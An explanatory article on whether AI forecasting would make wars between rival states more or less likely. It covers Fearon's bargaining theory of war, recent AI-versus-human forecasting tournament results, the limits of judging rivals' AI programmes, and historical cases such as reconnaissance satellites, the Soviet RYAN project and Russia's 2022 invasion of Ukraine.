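# AI forecasting and the risk of conflict between rival states and AI developers

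## Why do rivals fight when both would gain from a deal?

In international rivalry, AI forecasting means using artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate what a competitor can do, how much it will risk and how strong it will become. An AI advisor is a system that gives a decision-maker such estimates or recommends actions. Spies, diplomats and analysts have long made these estimates, and governments have sometimes gone to war because of their mistakes. Specialists disagree about whether better estimates would therefore mean fewer wars.

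*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the American research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes how AI could both reduce and increase the risk of conflict. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in the long, uncertain period before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as a human. During that period, rivals who cannot tell how far the other has got may miscalculate. Once AGI arrives, it could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they expect. If they believe a rival will soon be able to destroy their forces in one blow, they may attack first, even if the belief is false.

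A theory of war from the 1990s is compatible with both arguments. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states with sensible leaders ever fight when war is so destructive. He explained war as a failure of bargaining. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that this view has since replaced an older one in widely used textbooks, which held that states fight when they expect the gains to outweigh the losses.

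### The deals that beat war

Both sides in a war would have done better to reach the same outcome without the death and destruction. Leaders know this before the fighting starts, so an explanation of war has to show what stopped them from settling in advance. The lack of a world government to restrain them doesn't explain why they missed a deal that was better for both, and neither does each side's expectation that it would gain more than it lost. Fearon does not deny that some leaders are irrational, or that some benefit from wars while other people bear the harm. He sets those cases aside to find out whether rational leaders, acting for their states, could still end up fighting.

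Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as territory. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and the war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. By fighting, A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A therefore gains from any peaceful share above 0.5, and B gains from any share above 0.3, which leaves A with less than 0.7. Both are better off than at war with any peaceful split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7.

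The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. If p is A's chance of winning, and war would cause losses of a to A and b to B, the range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is the sum of the two losses, here 0.2. The range exists because war destroys value that the two sides could otherwise share.

A change in strength shifts the range of deals both sides prefer to war but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. B would have to give up more but would still prefer that to fighting. Lake and Wan explain that, in this theory, the stronger side can expect a better deal, but its strength doesn't make war more or less likely.

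The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, meaning they like a guaranteed half of the prize at least as well as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon thinks this is a safe assumption for people who want to keep their territory and their office, with Hitler as a possible exception. The result also assumes that the sides can split the prize, a condition discussed below.

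### Bargaining with a rival of unknown strength

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. Resolve is how much loss a side will accept rather than concede. Weapons and war plans are obvious examples of private information. A government may also know better than its rival what an ally will do, or how long its own people would support a war.

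Suppose now that, in the example of A and B, only A knows how strong it is. A may be weak, with a 0.5 chance of winning, or strong, with a 0.8 chance. Each side still loses 0.1 by fighting, so the smallest share A will accept is 0.4 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. B can make one offer, and if A refuses it, they fight. These numbers are illustrative.

| B's offer to A | If A is weak | If A is strong |
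|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A accepts, B keeps 0.6 | A fights, B expects 0.1 |
| 0.7 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 |

The generous offer guarantees peace and leaves B with 0.3. The low offer risks war. If s is the chance that A is strong, the low offer gives B an average of 0.6 × (1 − s) + 0.1 × s = 0.6 − 0.5s, which is more than 0.3 whenever s is below 0.6.

Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is strong. The low offer is then worth 0.45 to B, and the generous offer 0.3. B therefore makes the low offer, knowingly accepting a 30% risk of war. This choice is rational, and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes it as a trade-off between risk and return.

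If B now has perfect information about A's strength, it offers 0.4 to a weak A and 0.7 to a strong one. Either would accept, so the risk of war falls from 30% to zero. This is the simplest argument for expecting AI advisors to calm a crisis. But B gets the whole gain, with its average payoff rising from 0.45 to 0.51 while A's stays the same. And if B starts out more than 60% sure that A is strong, then without perfect information it offers 0.7 regardless, and even a weak A gets 0.7. Perfect information would reduce that weak A's payoff to 0.4, so it has a strong reason to hide its weakness from B's analysts.

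A secret about resolve can also prevent a deal. Suppose both sides agree that A would win a war with probability 0.6, but B doesn't know whether A would count the harm from fighting as 0.1 or 0.3. A more resolute A accepts nothing below 0.5, while a less resolute A settles for 0.3. B does better to offer 0.3 and risk war if it thinks A is more likely to be the less resolute type. Fearon used similar reasoning against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had argued that states which agree on their relative power are very unlikely to fight. Such states can still go to war because one of them misjudged the other's resolve.

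The one-offer rule matters to the result. In *Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining*, Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) analyse a model in which the two sides can reach an agreement after some delay, so uncertainty may lead to a long negotiation rather than a war. The 30% figure comes from the small one-offer game and is not an estimate for real crises.

### Why talk does not settle it

A strong A could try to prevent the war by telling B that it is strong, but a weak A would say the same, because being believed would raise its share from 0.4 to 0.7. B knows this and disregards the claim from either. Fearon proves a general version for a state that can announce anything without penalty. Unless its rival picks demands at random, the rival makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war does not change.

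He finds the pattern in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning proved accurate but had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

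Sometimes a state hides its strength because a secret loses its military value once the enemy learns it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance, provided that it attacked immediately. The two sides' estimates of their chances of winning therefore added up to far more than 100%. Japan had a much better intelligence service, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their army. If the Russians had known this too, they might have made the concessions over Korea and Manchuria that Japan wanted. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have been less likely to win if it had explained how its army planned to do so.

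A state can credibly inform a rival through a costly signal, an act that a state with different strength or intentions would not find worthwhile. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances and making public threats that would hurt a leader politically at home if not carried out. A state often shows its resolve by running a real risk of war, so a costly signal can raise the danger it was meant to reduce.

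The underlying problem, then, is whatever keeps the two sides from disclosing what they know. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies this to AI agents, arguing that their bargaining failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of capability, so general advances in AI may not solve them by default. An AI advisor would overcome the problem if it could discover A's strength without A's cooperation, but not if it worked only from public evidence. Lake and Wan infer that if the two sides cannot see each other's private information, outside observers cannot either, which makes wars hard to predict.

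Fearon's argument leaves one way for an advisor with no access to secrets to help. Two general staffs can look at the same facts and reach different conclusions simply because war is complicated. He calls this bounded rationality, meaning limits on people's ability to reason, and suggests that it may explain more disagreements about relative power than secret capabilities do. If secrets about strength usually caused these disagreements, leaders would lower their estimate of their own chances each time an adversary stood firm. He knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders very often revised their view of an adversary's resolve. If he is right, better analysis of evidence that both sides already hold could resolve some disagreements about strength without revealing any secrets.

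### Deals that neither side can trust

Rivals with no secrets from each other can still fail to make peace if either side cannot credibly promise to keep a deal once keeping it stops being in its interest. This is called a commitment problem. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers who each prefer peace to an open gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Although they understand each other perfectly, neither can rely on the other's word without a sheriff to enforce a truce.

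Attacking first can improve a state's odds so much that no peaceful division satisfies both sides. Suppose war costs are 0.1 for each side, and A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but only 0.45 if B does. A would then need a share of at least 0.65 to prefer peace, while B would let A have at most 0.55. Many divisions would still leave both better off than war if somebody could enforce them. With a smaller advantage, say 0.65 against 0.55, stable deals still exist, but their range is 0.1 instead of the 0.2 it would be with no first-strike advantage. Fearon thinks the smaller advantage is more realistic. European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first in 1914, but they had already lived at peace with the same military technology. He concludes that first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of stable deals, which makes other problems harder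 to solve.

A deal can fail when the thing in dispute would strengthen whichever side gets it, helping that side demand more later. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they feared he would use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, although on Fearon's reading both governments had clearly wanted to avoid it.

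Rivals might also fight over a prize that cannot be divided, such as a throne or a holy place. Fearon accepts this logic but gives it little weight, because most disputes involve several issues and states can compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, for example, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. When leaders reject such arrangements, the reason is usually domestic politics rather than the prize itself. Lake and Wan give somewhat more weight to religious or nationalist attachments to territory.

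Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. In the first example, war gives A an expected 0.5 and B an expected 0.3. If the prize cannot be split, the two could hold a lottery that awards it to A with probability 0.6. The lottery gives A an expected 0.6 and B an expected 0.4, so both prefer it to war. But neither can be sure that the other would hand over the prize after losing.

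### What an AI advisor might reveal

An advisor's forecast could be about a rival's present strength, its resolve or its future strength, and the theory gives no reason to expect all three kinds of forecast to have the same effect.

Knowledge of present strength can prevent a war, as in the one-offer example. If B learns that A's chance of winning is 0.8 rather than 0.5, B raises its offer and the war does not happen. Some of this knowledge concerns physical facts, such as how many missiles exist and whether they work, which an outside observer can at least look for.

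Resolve, meaning how much leaders and populations are prepared to suffer, is also private information, but they may not know it themselves in advance. Learning about a rival's resolve can also make war more likely. Powell objects that the standard models assume that fully informed states would never fight. In the 1930s Britain and France made repeated concessions while they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew increasingly confident that it faced an adversary it was unwilling to satisfy, and on Powell's reading it moved towards war as its uncertainty shrank.

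An expected shift in strength creates a commitment problem. Suppose an AI advisor tells both governments, correctly, that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 this year to 0.9 next year. Neither side is hiding anything. A promises to stay content with a share of 0.6, but from next year it could expect 0.8 by fighting, so B has no reason to believe the promise and may prefer to attack while its own odds are better. Fearon observes that such a war happens despite the two sides' agreement about relative power, and partly because of it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's causes of war to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and judges the commitment problem to be the greater danger.

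## How much can AI now tell one rival about another?

Until mid-2025, expert human forecasters usually beat AI systems by a clear margin at predicting world events. In 2026 that margin almost disappeared. But most of the evidence comes from questions about public events a few months away. A government in a dispute also wants to know what its rival is hiding, how the rival would react to a threat, and how strong the rival will be in several years.

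### Forecasting tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. The AI entrants, or bots, typically search the news, ask a language model for several forecasts and combine the answers. Their human opponents are ten "Pros", whom Metaculus picks for their record of accurate and well-explained forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* cover 99 shared questions from early 2026, such as what the average American petrol price would be in April and where March would rank among the warmest on record. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, then compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots.

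The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what happened. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros' probability. If the Pros gave 80% to an event that happened and the bots gave it 65%, the bots score −21. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for six seasons.

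| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros gave it. At −0.26 the figure is 99.7%. The margin of error in spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have had a modest lead. Individual Pros still took the top four places in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best, so a government would need to know which systems to trust.

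ForecastBench, a separate, ongoing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the test consists of "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of political violence. The rest are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster on market questions, the first named AI system to do so.

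In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects that the superforecasters in the comparison made their predictions in July 2024, working largely alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. The Institute itself warns that the statistical method it uses to link 2024 to the present grows less reliable with time. The Metaculus results are less open to this objection, because Pros answer new questions each season and can read and discuss one another's forecasts.

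Good Judgment's other complaint, that AI systems can copy market prices, matters more for secret affairs. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, which suggests that it was mostly copying them. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that by 11 August none of 527 ForecastBench entrants, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price it was given. A system can do well on market questions by repeating what traders collectively know, but traders may know nothing useful about a rival's hidden weapons.

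An AI system also won the seasonal Metaculus Cup on 5 September 2026, against hundreds of entrants, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

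At those prices, both sides in a dispute can afford good analysis of public evidence, which could ease the disagreements that Fearon attributed to the limits of human reasoning. Governments have begun to buy such analysis. The British forecasting company Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* in Hürriyet Daily News.

### Wars, threats and distant years

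Predicting that a war will continue is much easier than predicting that one will begin. Statistical systems such as ViEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecast deaths from armed conflict in each country months ahead. Recent fighting strongly predicts more fighting, but there are far fewer clues when a country is at peace, so such a system can score well on average while missing many new wars.

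The rarity of new wars makes this worse. Suppose a system reviews 1,000 cases of countries at peace, and war breaks out in 10 of them. If the system catches 8 of those outbreaks and raises a false alarm in only 5% of the other cases, it will issue 8 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so only about one warning in seven will be right. These numbers are illustrative, but wars between major powers are rarer than 10 in 1,000, so an even larger share of an equally accurate system's warnings would be false. ForecastBench does not show how well language models handle this problem, because its dataset score combines records of violence with share prices and Wikipedia statistics.

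Leaders also need to know what would happen *if* they acted. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes these conditional forecasts from ordinary ones. About a year before the essay, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters.

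Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Armies tend to mobilize when relations are already bad, so war may follow mobilization more often than it follows calm, even if mobilizing deters the enemy. A leader deciding whether to mobilize needs to know how mobilizing would change the risk of war, but nobody can rerun history without the mobilization to find out. The Institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilizations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. How far success in the game would carry over to real crises is unknown.

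The Metaculus Cup is also limited to forecasts up to four months ahead. A forecaster at Mantic told the Hindustan Times that human judgment is still better than AI at forecasting years ahead, although capable AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously. The forecasts that matter most for a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, are usually about events years away.

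### Surprise and judgment

Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting, and the tournament results support this. He does not expect AI to end strategic surprise. Analysts often lack the data that would have warned them, because nobody could collect it or because the law or secrecy rules kept it from them. An adversary can also corrupt the data or use its own AI systems to plant false signals, which Brenner calls spoofing. Even when the right information arrives, officials may misread it or distort it to suit their politics.

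The new scores do little to weaken this argument because they come from questions about things like the global temperature for March, which hardly anyone has the means or motive to falsify. A government preparing an attack has a strong reason to disguise its troop movements, and would try harder if it knew that its rival relied on an AI system to interpret them.

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology, describes an older form of the problem in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023). In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American project to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. Parnas argued that its software would have to rely on assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, that the enemy could make some of those assumptions wrong on the day of battle, and that the software could not be tested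 realistically beforehand. A system that has learned a rival's peacetime habits has the same weakness.

In *The More Dismal Science*, Lindsay (2024) argues more broadly that as AI makes prediction easier, data and human judgment become more valuable, because prediction depends on both. He had made the same case with Avi Goldfarb in 2022. Companies that use AI have plentiful data and many chances to train, but war is rare and confusing and offers few representative examples.

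The tournament results weaken the point about training examples. The leading bots match experts on varied short-term questions, including political ones, using general language models that were not trained specifically on those questions. A shortage of past wars may therefore hamper them less than it would a system that learns only from such wars. The shortage still makes their accuracy on great-power war hard to check, because it would take a very long record to tell skill from luck.

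"Judgment" can mean two abilities. One is an expert's feel for how events tend to go. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that this feel matters less than he once thought. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Lindsay means the other ability, deciding what is worth killing and dying for and how much risk to accept, which forecasting scores don't measure.

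Military AI can even make a rival's resolve harder to judge. A state that sends soldiers into danger shows that it will accept losses. Lindsay points out that when it sends drones instead, its opponent cannot tell whether it chose them because they work best or because it cannot bear casualties. The opponent then has reason to doubt the state's resolve and may test it, for example by attacking civilians. Lindsay cites evidence that militants under drone attack have tended to carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians, which is consistent with this explanation.

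### Looking into a rival's AI programme

Some parts of an AI programme are hard to hide. Large data centres show up in satellite images, and their power supplies limit how many chips they can run. Trade records and factory output help analysts estimate how many advanced chips a country has. Training methods are easier to hide because they fit on a hard drive, and a company can keep a finished model in-house for months before outsiders learn what it can do.

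Hidden differences in training methods can outweigh a visible lead in chips. Suppose that state A has twice as many chips as state B, and A knows only that B's training methods are between one and four times as efficient as its own. B's effective computing power is then somewhere between half of A's and twice A's, so A could count the chips perfectly and still not know who is ahead. Lindsay adds that having better AI doesn't guarantee being able to use it in war, because armed forces have to reorganize around new technology and often do so badly.

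A rival can learn only part of what it needs from public rankings of models. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which led a widely used index of AI performance. It looked far stronger than the Gemini model Google had announced two weeks earlier, but Zvi Mowshowitz noted in the weekly newsletter *AI #192* that outsiders could not yet use it. Any assessment of Google that a rival had based on the earlier model would already have been out of date.

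Developers can choose to reveal more. By December 2026 OpenAI had published figures on changes in its underlying models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It had also agreed to let in some outside evaluators, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197*. A company's published figures about itself raise the problem of cheap talk described in the first section unless somebody independent can check them. Espionage avoids that problem. In October security testers broke into Anthropic's internal messaging system through weaknesses in other companies' software, and a hostile intelligence service might have found the same route.

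### Who is ahead, and by how much?

Forecasting results offer one way to compare countries' AI models. In spring 2026 Metaculus gave 65 bots the same instructions but varied the model or the search method. The best bot, which used GPT-5.1 from the American company OpenAI, averaged 11.32 points against the other bots (error range 7.18 to 15.45). The best bot using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek averaged 7.22 (3.84 to 10.60). The two ranges overlap, and neither model was its country's best by the end of the year.

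Better software may also make up for weaker models. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, estimated that basic bots were improving by about 0.9 points a month as new models came out. In autumn 2025, the five best custom-built bots beat basic ones by 5 to 11 points, or roughly nine months of progress. A country whose models were nine months behind could therefore forecast about as well as the leader if it built better software around them and the leader did not.

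Opinions about the wider lead vary with what people are comparing. Mowshowitz, discussing new AI capabilities in code-breaking, treats American companies' closed models as well ahead. Veniamin Veselovsky, a co-founder of Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News that he was a little scared because "maybe Russia or China has better systems" for forecasting. Both claims are opinions rather than measurements, and tests of released models cannot show what systems a government keeps secret.

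Forecasts of future AI progress are even less reliable. The Metaculus review gave two projections of when AI systems would match top human forecasters. One, from ForecastBench, was November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. That range spans more than two years, even though researchers were measuring the skill continuously. The other, from Metaculus' own data, was June 2027 for bots that use a single prompt. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity, four months before ForecastBench's central date but within its range.

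*The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. It counts among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026, when they gave a 5% chance that AI would, within the year, solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems. Good forecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened and adjust a little. That method may fail for AI, where steady growth in computing power keeps producing unprecedented results.

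Some experts see no special problem, because AI capabilities advance together, so a run of bad forecasts may reflect one large mistake. If these experts are wrong, a government that relies on these forecasts will tend to expect a rival's breakthrough later than it comes. Telling an AI system to assume rapid progress does not correct the bias. According to experts at the Institute, the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what rapid progress would imply.

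## Has better information about rivals prevented wars in the past?

AI forecasters are too new to have a record in international crises, and the record of earlier technologies is mixed. Countries with reconnaissance satellites have suffered fewer major attacks than other countries. But in the 1980s a Soviet warning programme kept its operators looking for an attack that nobody was planning, and in 2022 an accurate American warning did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

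### Satellites and surprise attacks

In *Spying from Space* (2021), the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke compared countries with and without reconnaissance satellites. Their data cover 1950 to 2010 and include militarized disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another. They report in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that other states were less likely to attack satellite owners in major disputes, the kind that cause many casualties. The difference remained after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They call it statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but they do not give its size in their articles for general readers.

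They attribute the result mainly to the loss of surprise. Unlike a human spy, a satellite remains useful even when everyone knows about it, because hiding an army from it is hard and interfering with it could start a war. A government planning a large invasion therefore knows that its victim will see the troops gathering, and the victim has less reason to strike first out of fear.

Satellites may ease a commitment problem as well as reveal private information. By making surprise attacks harder, they could shrink a first-strike advantage that would otherwise rule out any stable deal, even if neither side learns anything about the other's resolve.

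Satellites can also help an attacker find targets. Early and Gartzke reply that when an advantage is obvious to everyone and hard to undo, the weaker side usually makes concessions instead of fighting. A secret advantage is more dangerous, because a government that threatened to exploit a weakness in its enemy's defences would prompt the enemy to fix it. The government is therefore tempted to attack while the weakness remains.

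The study's main weakness is that countries with satellites differ from other countries in many ways. The first three to operate them, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, all had nuclear weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites have no effect, and that a nuclear-armed country has a 1% chance of suffering a major attack in a given year, against 4% for any other country. If 80% of satellite owners have nuclear weapons but only 5% of other countries do, the average risk is 1.6% for satellite owners and 3.85% for the rest. Satellites would appear to cut the risk by more than half even though they had no effect. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but they work poorly when so few countries have one of the two technologies without the other.

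Some differences would bias the comparison the other way. Countries in long conflicts with a particular enemy are more likely to acquire satellites, which would make satellite owners look more prone to war than they otherwise would. The finding also covers only attacks on satellite owners, so it does not show that owning satellites makes a country less likely to attack others. The United States had the best satellites in the world when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

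Since about 2000, countries without satellites have been able to buy images from private companies. In Good Authority, a political science publication, Early and Gartzke report some evidence that access to these images also reduces aggression. Their test was limited because their data cover only about ten years in which commercial images were widely available.

### The Soviet search for signs of a nuclear attack

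Satellites are good at showing troops and missile sites, but a decision to attack is much harder to detect. In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to find out whether the United States had decided to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The project, called RYAN after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack", consisted of a computer model of relative power and a worldwide search for signs of preparation.

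A secret February 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) described the model, a program called VRYAN run by a special unit of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. VRYAN was meant to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power, and to warn when the Soviet Union had fallen so far behind that it might need to attack first.

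The program used more than 40,000 weighted pieces of data, according to the passages of the PFIAB report in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped*. It set American power at 100 and rated Soviet power against it. The designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at a rating of 60, but preferred 70 for extra margin. A rating of 40 meant that the Soviet Union was dangerously inferior.

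These thresholds depended on the designers' assumption that "decisive, overall superiority" might tempt the United States to strike first, as The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* explains. In the bargaining theory of war, a stronger United States could have demanded more from the Soviet Union, but its strength alone would not have made war more likely.

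Yuri Andropov, who launched RYAN as head of the KGB, seems to have reasoned in much the same way in private. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) quotes him telling East Germany's security minister in May 1981 that the Americans wanted military superiority so that they could defeat the Soviet Union without a war, and that "they are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them." He added that he might be wrong. If he was right, a falling VRYAN rating was a reason to expect harder American demands but only weak evidence about the chance of a missile attack.

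For the other part of the project, KGB officers and their colleagues in the Stasi, East Germany's security service, looked for visible preparations for war. A KGB catalogue of 1984 listed 292 indicators covering politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Agents were to watch the White House parking lot, the movements of senior officials and their families, and the treatment of important documents at the US National Archives. The KGB's London office had earlier received instructions to check how much blood the blood banks held. Some indicators, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet bloc would have prepared.

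The two services relied on such signs because they had no agent who could tell them about an American decision to attack. They seem never to have ranked the indicators or decided how many should cause alarm. By 1986 the Stasi could monitor 226 of them to some degree. If each had a 5% chance of appearing in a month when nobody was planning an attack, the Stasi would see about 11 warning signs in such a month. Without a record of ordinary months, it could not know that 11 was normal.

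The list could also miss a real attack. Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, recorded a warning about this from a visiting KGB general, Lev Shapkin. Shapkin said that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so the United States could launch a surprise attack without taking many of the steps on the list. He also worried that the number of indicators could mislead the analysts. He knew from Soviet experience that ambitious computer systems of this kind might never work, which is a reason to doubt that VRYAN did all that its designers intended.

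Moscow's handling of the reports made matters worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers abroad had to send alarming information even when they did not believe it. Their superiors then became alarmed and asked for more. Good information did not necessarily help. Soviet-bloc agents inside NATO headquarters learned a great deal about the alliance's arrangements for detecting and resisting an attack, but the KGB and the Stasi concluded that NATO could use the same arrangements to launch one.

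### Did RYAN add to the fear of 1983?

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Gordievsky recalled that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent urgent telegrams to its intelligence stations in Western Europe about an alert at American bases. There had been no such alert. The telegrams implied that the countdown to a nuclear attack might have begun.

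PFIAB later had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and it thought some of their forces had prepared to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. The National Security Archive (2015), a research organization that won the release of the PFIAB report after 12 years, takes the report as proof that the war scare was real. According to the Archive, the CIA had argued in a December 1983 analysis that Moscow was exaggerating the danger and did not expect a military confrontation soon.

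Even if Soviet leaders were frightened, RYAN may not have been the cause. They had other reasons for fear, above all the new American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet command centres within minutes. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, told his colleagues in May 1983 that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

Parts of RYAN were also still being planned. The head of KGB foreign intelligence said that Moscow had not yet made the central decisions about how to detect a surprise attack, in talks that the Stasi summarized on 7 November 1983, the day Able Archer began. The KGB set up its special RYAN division only in July 1984, and the Stasi did not begin systematic work until 1985. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, reviewed the recovered Stasi files and judged that RYAN was probably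 not central to the November crisis, contrary to the common view.

Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, has shifted his view in the same direction. *A Cold War Conundrum*, his earlier study for the CIA, described a Soviet leadership preoccupied with war. After seeing the Stasi files, he admitted that the stark tone of the KGB telegrams had influenced him too much. The last head of the KGB dismissed RYAN as mostly a stream of reports that no country planned to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days.

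RYAN probably helped to keep an existing fear alive, but the evidence does not show that it brought the Soviet Union close to attacking. The Soviet archives remain closed, and historians have no RYAN report from November 1983. The project was hard to stop, and in April 1989, long after relations with the United States had improved, KGB officers were still compiling monthly reports on signs of a surprise attack. Bernd Schaefer thinks it plausible that RYAN, by increasing Soviet anxiety, also contributed to Moscow's turn towards disarmament under Mikhail Gorbachev.

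### A correct warning that did not stop a war

The American government's information about Russia in 2021 and early 2022 was far better than anything RYAN produced. Satellites showed Russian forces gathering near Ukraine, and American officials publicized the build-up. Together with the British, they correctly predicted in several cases how, when and where Russia would attack. A few weeks before the invasion, Early and Gartzke argued in Good Authority that Russia could not achieve surprise and would need a huge, risky operation to win, which "could give Putin pause".

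Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Early and Gartzke responded in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails. One war does not refute a statistical claim about many countries, and Ukraine had had its own reconnaissance satellite only since January. But the case shows that an attacker may care little about losing surprise if it expects to win anyway.

The warnings forced Russian commanders to change some of their plans, according to Early and Gartzke, and helped Western governments organize sanctions faster and on a larger scale. American satellite images later helped Ukrainian soldiers find and destroy Russian armour. All of this increased Russia's losses from the invasion but did not prevent it.

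Russia used the visible troop build-up to demand concessions from NATO, and many observers thought that Vladimir Putin was bluffing. Sending the troops was expensive, but it could have been worthwhile whether Russia meant to invade or only wanted concessions, so it was not a costly signal of either intention.

More importantly, the warnings corrected other people's beliefs about Russia's plans, which Putin already knew, but his decision depended most on his own estimate of what an invasion would achieve. Russian forces advanced on Kyiv expecting a quick victory, stalled on the roads and eventually withdrew from the north.

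Such a mistake can rule out every deal that both sides would accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Russia believed it had a 0.9 chance of winning and would suffer losses worth 0.1 of whatever was in dispute. It would then insist on at least 0.8. If Ukraine put Russia's chance at 0.5 and its own losses at 0.2, it would concede at most 0.7, so no division would satisfy both. If Russia had instead correctly foreseen a 0.5 chance and losses of 0.3, it would have accepted anything above 0.2, leaving a bargaining range from 0.2 to 0.7. This result holds only if both sides could trust the deal. Russia's demand that NATO never admit Ukraine was about the future, so a commitment problem might have remained.

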